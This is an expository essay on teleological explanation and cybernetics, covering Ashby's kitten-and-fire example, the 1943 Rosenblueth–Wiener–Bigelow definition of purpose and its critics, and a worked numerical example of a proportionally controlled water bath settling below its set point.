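# Teleological systems: explaining purposeful behaviour and learning by feedback, and what the concept of a goal still adds

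## The problem of explaining behaviour by its end

A teleological system behaves as if an end it has not yet reached were steering it. Animals are the obvious examples, but machines such as thermostats and homing missiles behave similarly. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain made of ordinary matter could do this, and his standard example was a kitten and a fire. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he wrote that a kitten behaves unpredictably when it first meets a fire. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. The grown cat walks up and sits where the heat is moderate. If the fire burns low, the cat moves nearer, and if a hot coal falls out, the cat jumps away.

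Ashby preferred this example to any published laboratory experiment, partly because someone was unlikely to overturn it by finding a small technical flaw. It also represents many other cases, such as a student learning to use a compound microscope. When the specimen appears too far to the right, the student has to push the slide further right to centre it, the reverse of the normal hand movement. The student could not have an inborn mechanism for this situation, but after a few days of fumbling, they move the slide correctly.

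The cat adjusts its position from minute to minute, and over its life it has become better at doing so. Both facts need explaining. Most people will say that the cat moved when the fire burned low "to get warm", and that it no longer walks up to the flames because the new behaviour is better for it. Both answers explain something by what comes after it. The warmth follows the step towards the hearth, so when the cat's muscles contract, that warmth does not yet exist and cannot act on a nerve. Garson, a philosopher of biology, describes the same difficulty with organs. A kidney must be in the body before it can filter blood, so it is unclear how the filtering can explain why the kidney is there.

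Ashby refused to explain behaviour by its end, but he did not think the appearance of purpose was a mistake. Physiologists had shown in many ways how closely the brain resembles a machine, and psychologists had shown that animals behave in ways that deserve words like "purposeful" and "adaptive", however hard those words are to define. Some of his contemporaries had declared the two sets of facts incompatible, but Ashby wanted to keep both.

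### Three readings of "in order to"

A teleological explanation explains a behaviour or trait by the end it serves or leads to. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala gives a stricter version with two conditions. The thing explained must contribute to some state or property of the system it belongs to, and that contribution must be the reason the thing is there. The second condition rules out incidental effects. A cat sitting by the fire flattens the hearthrug, but nobody thinks it sits there to flatten the rug.

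How can a behaviour's contribution to an end be the reason the behaviour occurs? People who say that the cat moved in order to get warm may be making any of three claims, and much of the dispute over teleology comes from confusing them.

**A future event is a cause.** On this reading, the warmth the cat will feel at five past eight helps cause its step at eight o'clock. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called the belief that future events are agents in their own realization "a species of superstition". Ayala thinks teleology fell into disrepute because people equated it with this belief. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, had given much the same explanation a generation earlier.

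One good argument against the future-cause reading does not depend on any theory of time. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Such a knife has no future cutting that could act on the present. The same problem arises if the fire goes out while the cat is crossing the room. The cat crosses even though no warmth ever arrives, and whatever moves it when the fire stays lit presumably moves it this time too.

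Poręba (2024) offers a qualified defence of this reading in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*. He argues that the older idea of a final cause always meant the end itself, and that later philosophers made it respectable by replacing the end with a prior intention. He concludes that philosophers must either give up the view that a concept can be wholly present at a single point in space and time, or take backward causation seriously, with future causes understood in terms of probability. His argument rests on the nature of concepts and rational action. It offers no observation about cats or machines that present causes fail to explain, so it gives little reason to include the future in an account of them.

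A plan, image or expectation of a future result can cause an action because it exists before the action. Von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), uses the example of someone who jogs for their health. The jogger has come to believe, from past experience, that jogging improves health, and this present belief causes the jogging. The better health lies in the future and may never come. The cause therefore precedes its effect, and the explanation holds even if the belief turns out to be false, because a person can still act on it.

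Psychologists can legitimately explain behaviour by goals in this sense. Zerella (2025) writes in *Teleological Explanations* that if a man walks to the refrigerator to get food, an account that leaves out his goal is inadequate, because the goal was part of what moved him. Such an explanation requires something in the system that can represent the goal. Zerella thinks that human brains and many animal brains can do this, and that bones, genes and metabolic pathways probably lack the right kind of complexity. A cat might well expect warmth at the hearth, but its behaviour there does not prove that it does.

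**The behaviour tends towards an end.** This much weaker claim is only that the system reaches or keeps some condition despite interference, whatever causes it to do so. Ayala's examples include mammals regulating their body temperature and kidneys regulating the composition of the blood. Neither requires an intention, and Ayala is explicit that the end-state comes causally after the process it explains. An experimenter could test the claim on the cat without knowing anything about its brain, by carrying it to a cold corner, building up the fire, and seeing where it settles each time.

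The tendency reading may be too weak to explain anything. Water tends towards the sea, but nobody thinks that rivers have purposes. Poręba raises a subtler difficulty with the related claim that an organ works *as if* it had a purpose. This comparison requires something that literally has a purpose. If human purpose is also only an "as if", there is no real case to compare the organ with. This is a fair objection to teleology as metaphor, but it has less force against a description of what a system does when something pushes it off course, which makes no comparison with human intentions.

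In conversation, "The cat moved to get warm" fits all three claims equally well, but the evidence for each is quite different. A film of a cat repeatedly returning to the same warm spot is evidence of a tendency. Showing that the cat has a representation requires examining its internal workings or finding behaviour that no simpler mechanism would produce.

### Vitalists and mechanists

Around 1900 many biologists thought they had to choose between a special principle of life and no purpose at all. Vitalism is the belief that a vital force outside the ordinary material world animates living things. Its best-known champion was the German embryologist Hans Driesch. He began with a "machine theory" of development. According to the encyclopedia entry *Driesch, Hans Adolf Eduard (1867–1941)*, he decided only in 1895 that mechanistic principles could not explain his own experiments. The key evidence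 was that when a sea urchin embryo is separated into two halves, the halves can still develop into full organisms. Driesch attributed this to entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle, which the Psi Encyclopedia defines as the property of having one's goal in oneself.

Explaining development by its end is appealing because half an embryo can grow into a whole animal, as if that were its goal, whereas most machines stop working when cut in half.

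Mechanists held that physics and chemistry could explain life without any such extra principle. The physiologist Jacques Loeb described his own sea urchin experiment in *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* (1912). He kept unfertilized eggs for about two hours in sea water made more concentrated with salt or sugar, then returned them to normal sea water. They developed into swimming larvae, some of which formed an intestine and a skeleton. Loeb argued that if a change in a salt solution can start a new individual, there is no reason to suppose that a "life principle" enters the egg at fertilization. He compared the idea to explaining evaporation by the departure of water's "aquosity", a joke he borrowed from Thomas Huxley.

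Loeb also dismissed *Zielstrebigkeit*, the German term for goal-striving, as a play on words. He argued that the parts of an organism fit together because organisms whose parts do not fit soon die, so we rarely see them. He had kept hybrid embryos of distantly related fish alive for over a month. They had eyes, brains and beating hearts, but in many of them the blood never began to circulate. About 10,000 species of bony fish exist, which makes 100,000,000 crosses possible, and Loeb estimated that only about one in ten thousand of these could live.

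Neither Driesch nor Loeb explains the kitten's behaviour. Driesch's entelechy names the puzzle but doesn't explain how an entelechy moves a cell. Loeb's experiment shows that chemistry can replace the sperm as a trigger, but it doesn't explain how half an embryo makes a whole one. His argument from survival is stronger and would explain why cats are born with well-adapted reflexes. It doesn't explain why one kitten behaves better in front of a fire this month than last, because that kitten has neither died nor had descendants. To explain that change, a mechanist needs a mechanism that works within a single life.

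### What a thermostat does

The cyberneticians proposed feedback as the mechanism. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and writers sometimes date it from the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and his colleagues. A room with a heater and a thermostat shows how feedback works and provides a few terms that also apply to cats.

A *variable* is a measurable quantity that has a definite numerical value at every instant. Ashby's test was whether a pointer on a dial could show it. Air temperature and the current through a heater are both variables. A real room has an unlimited number of them, including the colour of the wallpaper, so whoever studies it has to choose which ones to include. Ashby used the word *system* for the chosen list rather than for the physical room. The *state* of the system is the set of values of its variables at one instant. If the list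 is air temperature and heater current, "19 degrees, heater off" is one state and "19 degrees, heater on" is another.

Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 20 degrees, and someone opens a window on a cold day. The open window is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that pushes a variable away from where the system would otherwise hold it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, lists draughts and changes in the weather as other examples. The air cools to 19 degrees. A strip inside the thermostat, made of two metals that shrink at different rates, bends as it cools until it touches a contact and completes a circuit, which turns on the heater. As the air warms, the strip straightens and breaks the circuit.

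Each event in that story is caused by the one just before it. But the chain forms a loop, from air to strip to heater and back to air, so a fall in temperature has effects that reduce the fall. This is *negative feedback*, called "negative" because the effect opposes the original change. If we rearrange the contact so that the strip touches it when the air is warm, the same parts with the dial in the same position will leave a cold room cold and make a hot room hotter. This is positive feedback, and it shows that a thermostat needs a loop that counteracts temperature changes as well as a setting.

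The 20 on the dial is the *reference value*, or set point, which the controller compares with the temperature it measures. The *error* is the difference between the two, here one degree. Turning the dial moves the contact, and the gap between the contact and the strip depends on how far the room is from the chosen temperature, so a thermostat this simple responds to the error without calculating it as a number. Real thermostats switch on slightly below the setting and off slightly above it, so the room's temperature varies within a narrow band.

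Heylighen and Joslyn describe a goal as something that determines a process yet lies in the future, which is the original puzzle. In a thermostat, the present position of a contact determines when the heater comes on. The future state, a room at 20 degrees, determines nothing, and the contact stays where the householder put it even if the fuel runs out and the room never warms up. Von Glasersfeld makes the same point about feedback devices generally, that the goal is inside the mechanism and not in the future.

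Much of this carries over to the grown cat. The variable is the warmth of its skin, and the fire burning low is a disturbance. When its skin cools, the cat steps towards the hearth and warms up. But the cat has no dial on which someone has set a temperature. An observer can measure roughly how warm it is where the cat settles, but cannot tell from this whether the cat's brain stores a value and compares its skin temperature with it, or whether tendencies to approach and withdraw simply balance at that distance. The kitten does not yet have a feedback loop that acts in the right direction, so how it acquires one also needs explaining. Ashby proposed a search among possible connections that stops when the behaviour becomes stable.

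Some philosophers doubt that an account of this kind can replace teleology. Ayala accepts that every teleological explanation is compatible with a causal one, but he thinks that translating the first into the second leaves out that the system is organized towards an end and that this end is why the part exists. Tugby goes further and argues that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible feature of the world.

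Ashby and the cyberneticians argued against such views that a goal does not have to appear among the causes of purposeful behaviour, or of the learning that produces it. The present state of the animal or machine, its present surroundings and the loops that connect them are enough. A setting, where there is one, is another present part of the mechanism. They also argued that the goal remains useful for describing, designing and comparing mechanisms. "Keeps the room at 20 degrees" describes a gas boiler and a heat pump equally well, though they share few parts. An engineer can design for that goal, and a buyer can compare two thermostats by how far the room strays from 20 degrees when somebody opens a window.

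## Purpose defined as behaviour corrected by error

The thermostat shows how a loop of present causes can hold a temperature steady, but not which other things count as purposeful, or why something like a clock should not. Rosenblueth and colleagues tried to define the distinction in 1943. Their paper grew out of a weapons project, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to calculate where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but through it Wiener came to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and how someone intends them to be. He and Bigelow extended the idea to animals and people with Wiener's friend Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist.

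### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin their paper by choosing a method. An investigator can study how an object works inside, or can ignore the inside and record only what affects the object (its input) and what the object changes around it (its output). Rosenblueth and colleagues choose the second method, which they call behaviouristic. They define "behaviour" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they narrow it in four steps.

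They first divide behaviour by where its energy comes from. A thrown object is passive, because the throw supplies all its energy. So is a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays in the air around it. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for its output, although it may have stored that energy earlier. A cat walking to the hearth is active even if the energy came from its breakfast.

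Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and purposeless otherwise. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Some machines are purposeful by this definition and others are not. People design roulette wheels to have no purpose. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but its movement doesn't lead to a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. It is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, and the paper therefore calls such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

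These examples don't fit the scheme perfectly. The paper also calls the purposeless class "random", which poorly describes a clock's regular motion. The roulette wheel should have been excluded at the first step, because the croupier's hand supplies its energy.

They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defend it by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the drink, and the muscles follow without separate orders. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex also produces a movement, but in their view the electrode activates only the output pathways and no purpose. This seems inconsistent with their own method, because the two arm movements could look the same from outside. An observer could still tell them apart by blocking the arm. The thirsty person would reach round the obstacle, while the stimulated arm would presumably just push against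 it.

The third division is between purposeful behaviour with feedback and without it. With feedback, signals from the goal keep modifying the object's behaviour on the way. A snake striking at a frog acts without feedback, because the strike is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Another example without feedback is a machine set to hit a shining object although it cannot detect light.

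That second example does not fit easily with the paper's statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. The snake meets this requirement because it saw the frog before it struck, but the blind machine never receives a signal. It is hard to see why the machine counts as purposeful when a gun does not, since a person aimed both.

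Feedback does not guarantee success. Suppose a machine that follows a light finds the light 10 degrees to its right, and always turns by half the error it detects. The error falls to 5 degrees, then to 2.5. If it instead turns by two and a half times the error, it turns 25 degrees and ends up 15 degrees off on the other side. The next correction leaves it 22.5 degrees off on the first side. Each correction is in the right direction but so large that the error grows. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

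The last division is between behaviour that predicts and behaviour that does not. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either, because the strength of a smell indicates distance but not where the quarry is heading. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which the authors call first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. The authors thought rats and dogs probably could not manage the third or fourth order.

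Prediction does not make the future a cause of behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse extrapolates from where the mouse has already been, so if the mouse doubles back, the cat arrives at the wrong place.

### Why they kept the word "teleological"

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow kept the word "teleological" despite its bad reputation. They thought that scientists, in rejecting causes that come after their effects, had also stopped recognising that some behaviour has a purpose, and that certain animals and machines couldn't be described properly without recognising this. A homing torpedo and a falling bomb both obey deterministic laws, but only the torpedo adjusts its course according to how far it is from pointing at its target. "Teleological" marks that difference, so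 its opposite is "non-teleological", and teleological behaviour can be deterministic.

They declined to discuss final causes and said that purposefulness in their sense was independent of causality of any kind. That goes too far, because to say that error controls a torpedo is to say that a different error would have turned the rudder differently. This is a claim about causes, even though an observer can test it by moving the target, without opening the torpedo.

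Cybernetics used the word "teleological" only briefly. According to Nahas's *Organisms as Agents* (2025), Wiener and two colleagues met in 1944 and considered calling their group the Teleological Society. In 1946, the first of the Macy conferences, where the new field took shape, had "Teleological Mechanisms" in its title. By the time Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948, the interest in teleology had gone. Nahas suggests that "information" replaced it as the link between machines and living things, without bringing two thousand years of argument with it. *The Things We Do*, a later book on purposeful behaviour, notes that "purpose" appears in the index of *Cybernetics* only under "purpose tremor", the patient's trouble with the glass of water.

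### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, criticised the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). *Philosophy of Science* printed the paper, a reply and his rejoinder in the same October issue. Taylor takes the 1943 wording literally and examines what it would count as purposeful.

He starts by arguing that if behaviour means any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object is behaving whenever something moves past it, as a church is when a bus goes by.

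In the paper, the goal is the final condition in which an object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else. Taylor notes that the paper uses "correlation" once and never defines it. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. The word can also mean a constant relation between kinds of things, like that between the hands of a clock. He thinks the authors had the looser meaning in mind, and that the stricter one would not change their argument.

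Together, these make nearly all behaviour purposeful, because whatever an object does, it finishes in some relation to something. Suppose a clock runs down at ten past four, just as a train is passing. It has reached a final condition, at a definite time, in relation to another event. Under the 1943 wording, it is unclear why stopping as the train passed was not the clock's goal. The problem is worse than vagueness, because even a definition with unclear boundaries excludes some things, and this one excludes almost nothing that runs on its own energy.

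The definition of purpose is tighter when limited to negative feedback, but Taylor shows that negative feedback can be described without mentioning a goal. He restates it as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing, which describes the loop just as well. He doubts that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, a thermostat that holds the air near 20 degrees also holds its metal strip near a certain curvature. We call the temperature the goal and the curvature a means, apparently because the temperature of the room is what matters to us.

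In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. Their main answer was that purpose is useful in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act, without speculating about the inner nature of whatever is acting. They imagined a car following a man down the road to run him over, and asked how much our analysis of the car's behaviour would have to change if sensors and mechanical controls replaced the driver. They argued that people, as objects of scientific inquiry, do not differ from machines.

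The man in the road would certainly jump either way. The example also reflects the fact that we learn about other people's purposes largely by watching what they do. But it shows only that behaviour is evidence of purpose, and Rosenblueth and Wiener needed the stronger conclusion that purpose is nothing more than a pattern in behaviour.

In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that he should have said what he took purpose to be, and he explained it by desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Ducasse had given a similar analysis in 1926 in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. He required that the agent of a purposive act want some result, believe that the act will lead to it, and act because of both. On this account, an observer may learn the purpose by watching the act, but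 the agent usually knows it without watching. People know why they are walking to the kitchen before they get there.

Taylor also denied that the cybernetic idea was new. He traced it to a 1917 paper by the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who used thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples. Perry's working definition, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, was that an action is purposive when it is determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. This is closer to Taylor's view than to the way a thermostat works. Stevenson Smith had collected many cases of self-correction even earlier, in 1914, and described them as "auto-adjustment" without mentioning purpose.

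Taylor won the argument about the wording. A "final condition" in "definite correlation" with something is no test of purpose, and the reply did not turn it into one. The narrower idea of control by error survives, because an experimenter can check for it by interfering. Hold the hands of the clock still for five minutes and it will run five minutes slow from then on. Push the torpedo off course and it will turn back towards the ship. This is a real difference between the two machines, whatever we decide to call it. (Sorting systems by how they respond to interference raises problems of its own, which later philosophers worked on at length.)

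The exchange did not settle whether self-correction counts as purpose. Nearly thirty years later, the American control theorist Powers (1978) listed the 1943 paper, along with his own work, among the attempts to deal with inner purposes, and judged that none of these qualitative arguments had settled the issue.

### Searching for something that is not there

Another of Taylor's objections is more serious because it also applies to the feedback branch. A man who searches every drawer in his house for a key that fell down a drain yesterday is plainly acting with a purpose. But on the 1943 definition, his goal is a condition in which he reaches a definite relation to another object, and the key is out of his reach. Signals from the key can't be guiding him either, because none reach him. If he were looking for something that has never existed, such as the fountain of youth, the relation would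 be impossible.

The obvious repair is to locate the goal inside the system, like a thermostat's reference value. The man might carry a stored description of the key, compare it with each thing he sees, and go on until something matches. For the same reason, a machine that scans parcels for a label none of them bears would run to the end of the belt. It keeps going because the stored label doesn't match the labels it detects, and both are present during the search.

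I think this repair works for a search, but it requires looking inside the machine, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out to classify behaviour without doing that. An observer who has seen the parcel scanner find nothing would have to examine what it has stored to know that it is looking for a particular label. The light-following machine has no stored description of a light, so in a dark room nothing in its behaviour or its mechanism distinguishes looking for a light from standing idle.

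The goal a machine stores may not describe the target its users intend. If a torpedo homes on propeller noise and the ship tows a louder decoy, the torpedo will hit the decoy. The navy that fired it will call this a miss, but the error the torpedo was correcting has gone to zero. A man who picks up the wrong key finds out when it won't turn in the lock, and he goes back to searching. A machine could do this too if it had a further feedback loop that tested what it had found. Without one, the distinction between hitting the target and making a mistake comes from the navy. *The Things We Do* makes a related complaint, that early cybernetics had not yet explained how a system can represent a purpose or where the purpose comes from.

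The man looking for the missing key receives no signals from it, so purposeful behaviour does not always depend on signals from its goal. His search is not evidence that causes can lie in the future, because he acts on a belief he already has, as does someone who jogs for their health.

### Having a purpose and carrying one out

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas raised a different objection to the paper in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He was willing to compare a torpedo's detector with a sense organ and its rudder with a limb. But he argued that the torpedo only carries out the purpose of the people who built and fired it, and would be no worse off if it missed.

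Jonas argued that an animal doesn't only sense and move. It also feels hunger or fear, so it matters to the animal how things turn out, and this concern makes its sensing and moving work together. He traced the concern to metabolism. A living body lasts only as long as it keeps taking in material and rebuilding itself, so it has to be active to exist at all, whereas a feedback machine still exists when it is switched off.

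"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) lists deep differences in how machines and organisms are built. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side, while a television receiver scans its picture one point at a time, like a retina with a single cone. Nahas reads the paper's argument as a comparison of relations, in which a torpedo is related to its surroundings as a cat is to its own, and this can hold even if the torpedo cares about nothing.

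The 1943 paper called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but it and its critics meant different things by "intrinsic". In the paper, a purpose is intrinsic if reaching the goal is part of how the machine works, as it is for the torpedo but not the gun. In the tradition that Nahas traces back to Aristotle and Kant, a purpose is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's own activity, as when an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces. Neither a torpedo nor a knife has an intrinsic purpose in this second sense. Nahas sides with the critics, and argues that a goal must belong to some agent and that cyberneticians never said what the agent was.

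A cybernetic answer can begin with where purposes come from. Someone sets a thermostat, but a cat inherits its reactions to heat and cold from ancestors that those reactions happened to keep alive. Falk (1981) defends negative feedback as an account of purpose along these lines, arguing that evolution explains how feedback systems arise in nature but is not itself a feedback system or a process with a purpose. If that is right, the cat's efforts to stay warm carry out nobody else's purpose. Falk acknowledges that people find this unsatisfying because it leaves a role for chance. It is still a good reply to anyone who thinks that every feedback loop must carry out the purpose of someone outside it.

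It doesn't answer the point about having something at stake, which requires the cybernetician to look at what the loops regulate. A cat's temperature is what Ashby called an essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. The loops that regulate it therefore help maintain the body that contains them, whereas the torpedo's loop leads to the torpedo's destruction. Machines can also maintain themselves to some extent. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, that could return to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Jonas could fairly reply that a tortoise with a flat battery can still be recharged, whereas a cat that starves dies.

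Even that contrast is not quite as sharp as he needs. Tardigrades, animals less than about a millimetre long, can dry out until their metabolism almost stops, and then revive when they get wet. A dried tardigrade continues to exist without maintaining itself. More importantly, self-maintenance is a physical arrangement. Someone who explains behaviour by present causes can accept that organisms have it and torpedoes don't, and can add it to the conditions for having a purpose.

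Jonas was therefore right that correcting errors is not enough to give a machine a purpose of its own. But his argument does not show that an animal's purposes need any cause beyond its present body and surroundings. He also meant that the outcome matters to the animal as something it feels. The 1943 method records only an object's inputs and outputs, so it can neither establish this nor rule it out.

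## Goal-seeking explained as physical stability

Rosenblueth and colleagues classified purposeful behaviour from the outside and left open how a mechanism produces it. Ashby wanted to explain the mechanism, and in *Design for a Brain* he argued that goal-seeking is a form of physical stability. The same kind of account therefore covers a pendulum settling at the bottom of its swing, a thermostat, and a gun that tracks an aeroplane.

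### Ashby's ban on explanation by ends

Before describing any mechanism, Ashby limited the kinds of explanation he would use. He assumed that living matter is the same as all other matter, so he could not appeal to vital tendencies. He used a psychological concept only if he could show it in objective form in something non-living. He also banned teleological explanations of behaviour. He held that an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical nature at that moment allows nothing else, and never because the action will benefit it later.

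His reason was that such an explanation would be circular. Ashby was trying to explain where apparently goal-directed behaviour comes from. Saying that the cat moves to the warm spot because the warmth will do it good assumes that cats tend to do what is good for them, which is what he wanted to explain.

Whether the charge of circularity holds depends on the question. If someone asks why a laboratory bought a thermostat, "to keep the water warm" is a good answer, because the question isn't about where the buyer's wishes come from. Ashby explained coughing by its usefulness, since animals that were worse at clearing their windpipes were less likely to survive. This explanation keeps to his rule because it cites benefits that the animal's ancestors had already received, and the rule excludes only benefits that the animal itself has yet to receive.

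Ashby's ban on explanation by ends was a rule of method, so it didn't prove that goal-seeking could be explained without them. He needed to show, at least in simple cases, that present causes are enough to explain it.

### Feedback and stability

Engineers used feedback long before anyone had a theory of it. *The Things We Do* mentions an oil lamp from the third century BC that kept its own oil at the right level, and dates James Watt's governor for steam engines to 1788. In Watt's device, the engine spins a pair of weights. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the weights fall inwards and the valve opens.

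Ashby drew this as a ring of arrows, from engine speed to the distance between the weights, then to the flow of steam, and back to speed. He was concerned that the arrows might seem to rest on metaphysical knowledge of causes, so he explained how anyone with access to the engine could find them by experiment. If the experimenter holds the steam flow constant and runs the engine at several speeds, the distance between the weights changes each time. If the experimenter keeps the steam constant and changes the distance between the weights instead, the speed stays the same. Speed therefore acts directly on the weights, but the weights act on speed only through the steam.

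A cube resting on one face is stable and a cone balanced on its point is unstable, but Ashby pointed out that a square card balanced on one edge is both stable and unstable. It falls if someone pushes it at right angles to the edge, but in theory it stays up if they push it along the edge. Because the answer depends on which movements we measure, he defined stability for a system's behaviour and not for the object. A system is stable in a region of states if it never leaves that region after starting anywhere inside it. A *resting state* is a state that the system does not leave unless something disturbs it.

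Ashby's example was a thermostat set to 37 degrees after somebody has raised its temperature to 40. If the thermostat works, an observer can give limits for the temperatures that follow, perhaps 36 and 40. If one component is reversed, the observer can't give limits without considering new facts, such as the melting point of the solder.

When a pendulum is pushed to either side, a force pulls it back towards the centre. Ashby imagined a medieval scientist concluding that the pendulum "seeks the centre". He accepted "goal-seeking" as a description of such behaviour, as long as it carried no metaphysical implications. Philosophers still disagree about whether a pendulum really has a goal. Ashby saw no limit to how complex the behaviour could become. For example, an automatic anti-aircraft gun could receive radar echoes from both the target and its own bursting shells, and correct its aim to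 bring the two together. He thought nobody watching it fire could distinguish it from a gun with a human crew.

Ashby also wrote that every stable system returns to its resting state after a displacement, but this does not follow from his definition. A pendulum without friction would never swing beyond its release point, so it would be stable by that definition, but it would never come to rest. To explain goal-seeking, he has to show for each system that the deviation shrinks as well as stays within limits.

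Stability is a property of a whole system, not of any of its parts. In one kind of gas thermostat, heat makes a capsule swell, the capsule moves a lever, the lever turns a gas tap, the tap changes the flow of gas, the flow changes the flame, and the flame heats the capsule. If each of these six effects could run in either direction, there would be 64 combinations, and in half of them a rise in temperature would end up reducing the flame. Reversing the lever in a working thermostat makes it overheat, and reversing the tap as well makes it work again. The designer therefore can't tell which way round the lever should go without knowing about the other five effects.

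Two systems that are stable separately can be unstable together. Suppose each of two tanks loses 1 degree a minute for every degree it is above its normal temperature. When they are connected, each also gains 2 degrees a minute for every degree the other is above normal. If both start 1 degree too warm, each loses 1 degree a minute but gains 2, so both get hotter at an increasing rate.

### A heated bath in numbers

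A laboratory keeps a water bath in a room at 10 °C, with the dial of its temperature controller at 37 °C. If T is the temperature of the water, this equation gives the rate at which T changes, in degrees per minute:

dT/dt = −a(T − E) + k(r − T)

The first term is the heat the water loses to the room. E is the room's temperature, 10 degrees, and a is 0.1, so the water cools by a tenth of a degree a minute for every degree it is warmer than the room. The second term is the controller. The reference value r is 37, and r − T is the error. With k at 0.9, the heater warms the water by 0.9 degrees a minute for every degree of error. If the water is above 37 degrees, the controller cools it at the same rate.

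With these numbers the equation reduces to dT/dt = 34.3 − T. Water below 34.3 degrees warms up and water above 34.3 degrees cools down, so 34.3 is the resting state. The solution is T = 34.3 + (T₀ − 34.3)e^(−t), where T₀ is the starting temperature and t is the time in minutes. Any deviation from 34.3 degrees shrinks by about 63 per cent every minute.

| Start | After 1 min | After 2 min | After 3 min | After 5 min |
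|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 25.4 | 31.0 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| 37 °C | 35.3 | 34.7 | 34.4 | 34.3 |
| 50 °C | 40.1 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

A bath that starts at its setting of 37 degrees cools. The error is zero, so the heater is off, but the water at first loses 2.7 degrees a minute to the room. It cools to 34.3 degrees, where the error is 2.7 degrees and the heater supplies 2.43 degrees a minute, equal to the loss to the room at that temperature. By Ashby's definition, the bath is stable in the region from 30 to 40 degrees but not in the region from 36 to 38, which contains the setting.

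So the setting and the resting state are different. The dial is set to 37 and the room is at 10 degrees, but the bath settles at 34.3, a number that no part of the apparatus stores. The resting state, (aE + kr)/(a + k), depends on all four constants. If the room warms to 20 degrees, the bath will settle at 35.3. To make it settle at 37 in the colder room, someone would have to turn the dial to 40.

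Engineers call this *proportional control*, because the correction is proportional to the error, and *PID Control*, a textbook chapter on the commonest type of controller, notes that it normally leaves some error behind. The size of that error depends on the strength of the controller compared with the losses. Here k is nine times a, and the remaining error is one tenth of the 27 degrees between the room and the setting. (Other controllers can remove it.)

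Watt's governor has the same defect. Ashby correctly wrote that it returns the engine to its usual speed after a transient disturbance, but a permanent change in the load changes the speed permanently. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed in *On Governors* (1868) that with such a device, a lasting increase in driving power produces a lasting increase in speed, though a much smaller one than the engine would have without it. He called these devices, including Watt's, "moderators" and kept the word "governor" for machines that go on increasing the correction for as long as the speed is too high.

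Reversing two wires changes the controller's sign, so that it cools the water when it is below 37 degrees and heats it when it is above. The equation becomes dT/dt = 0.8T − 32.3. There is still a resting state, at about 40.4 degrees, but it is unstable, like the cone balanced on its point. Water that starts at 41 degrees reaches boiling point in just under six minutes, and water that starts at 40 degrees reaches freezing point in about the same time. The dial is set to 37 throughout, so the setting itself does not draw the water towards that temperature.

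Feedback with the right sign can still make a system unstable. Suppose the thermometer is at the end of a long pipe, so the controller responds to the temperature the bath had some time ago. With these constants, a delay of more than about 1.9 minutes makes the bath's temperature swing above and below 34.3 degrees, further each time. Maxwell described a real case of instability in a governor of adjustable strength built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. Stronger settings corrected the speed faster, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft jerked.

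### The elimination argument

The bath lets us set out the case against goals as causes in three premises and a conclusion.

1. The present state of the bath and its surroundings fixes what the bath does next.
2. The error that drives the controller is a present quantity.
3. The bath's arrival at 34.3 degrees, from any start, follows from these present facts.
4. Therefore no future temperature is among the causes of the bath's behaviour.

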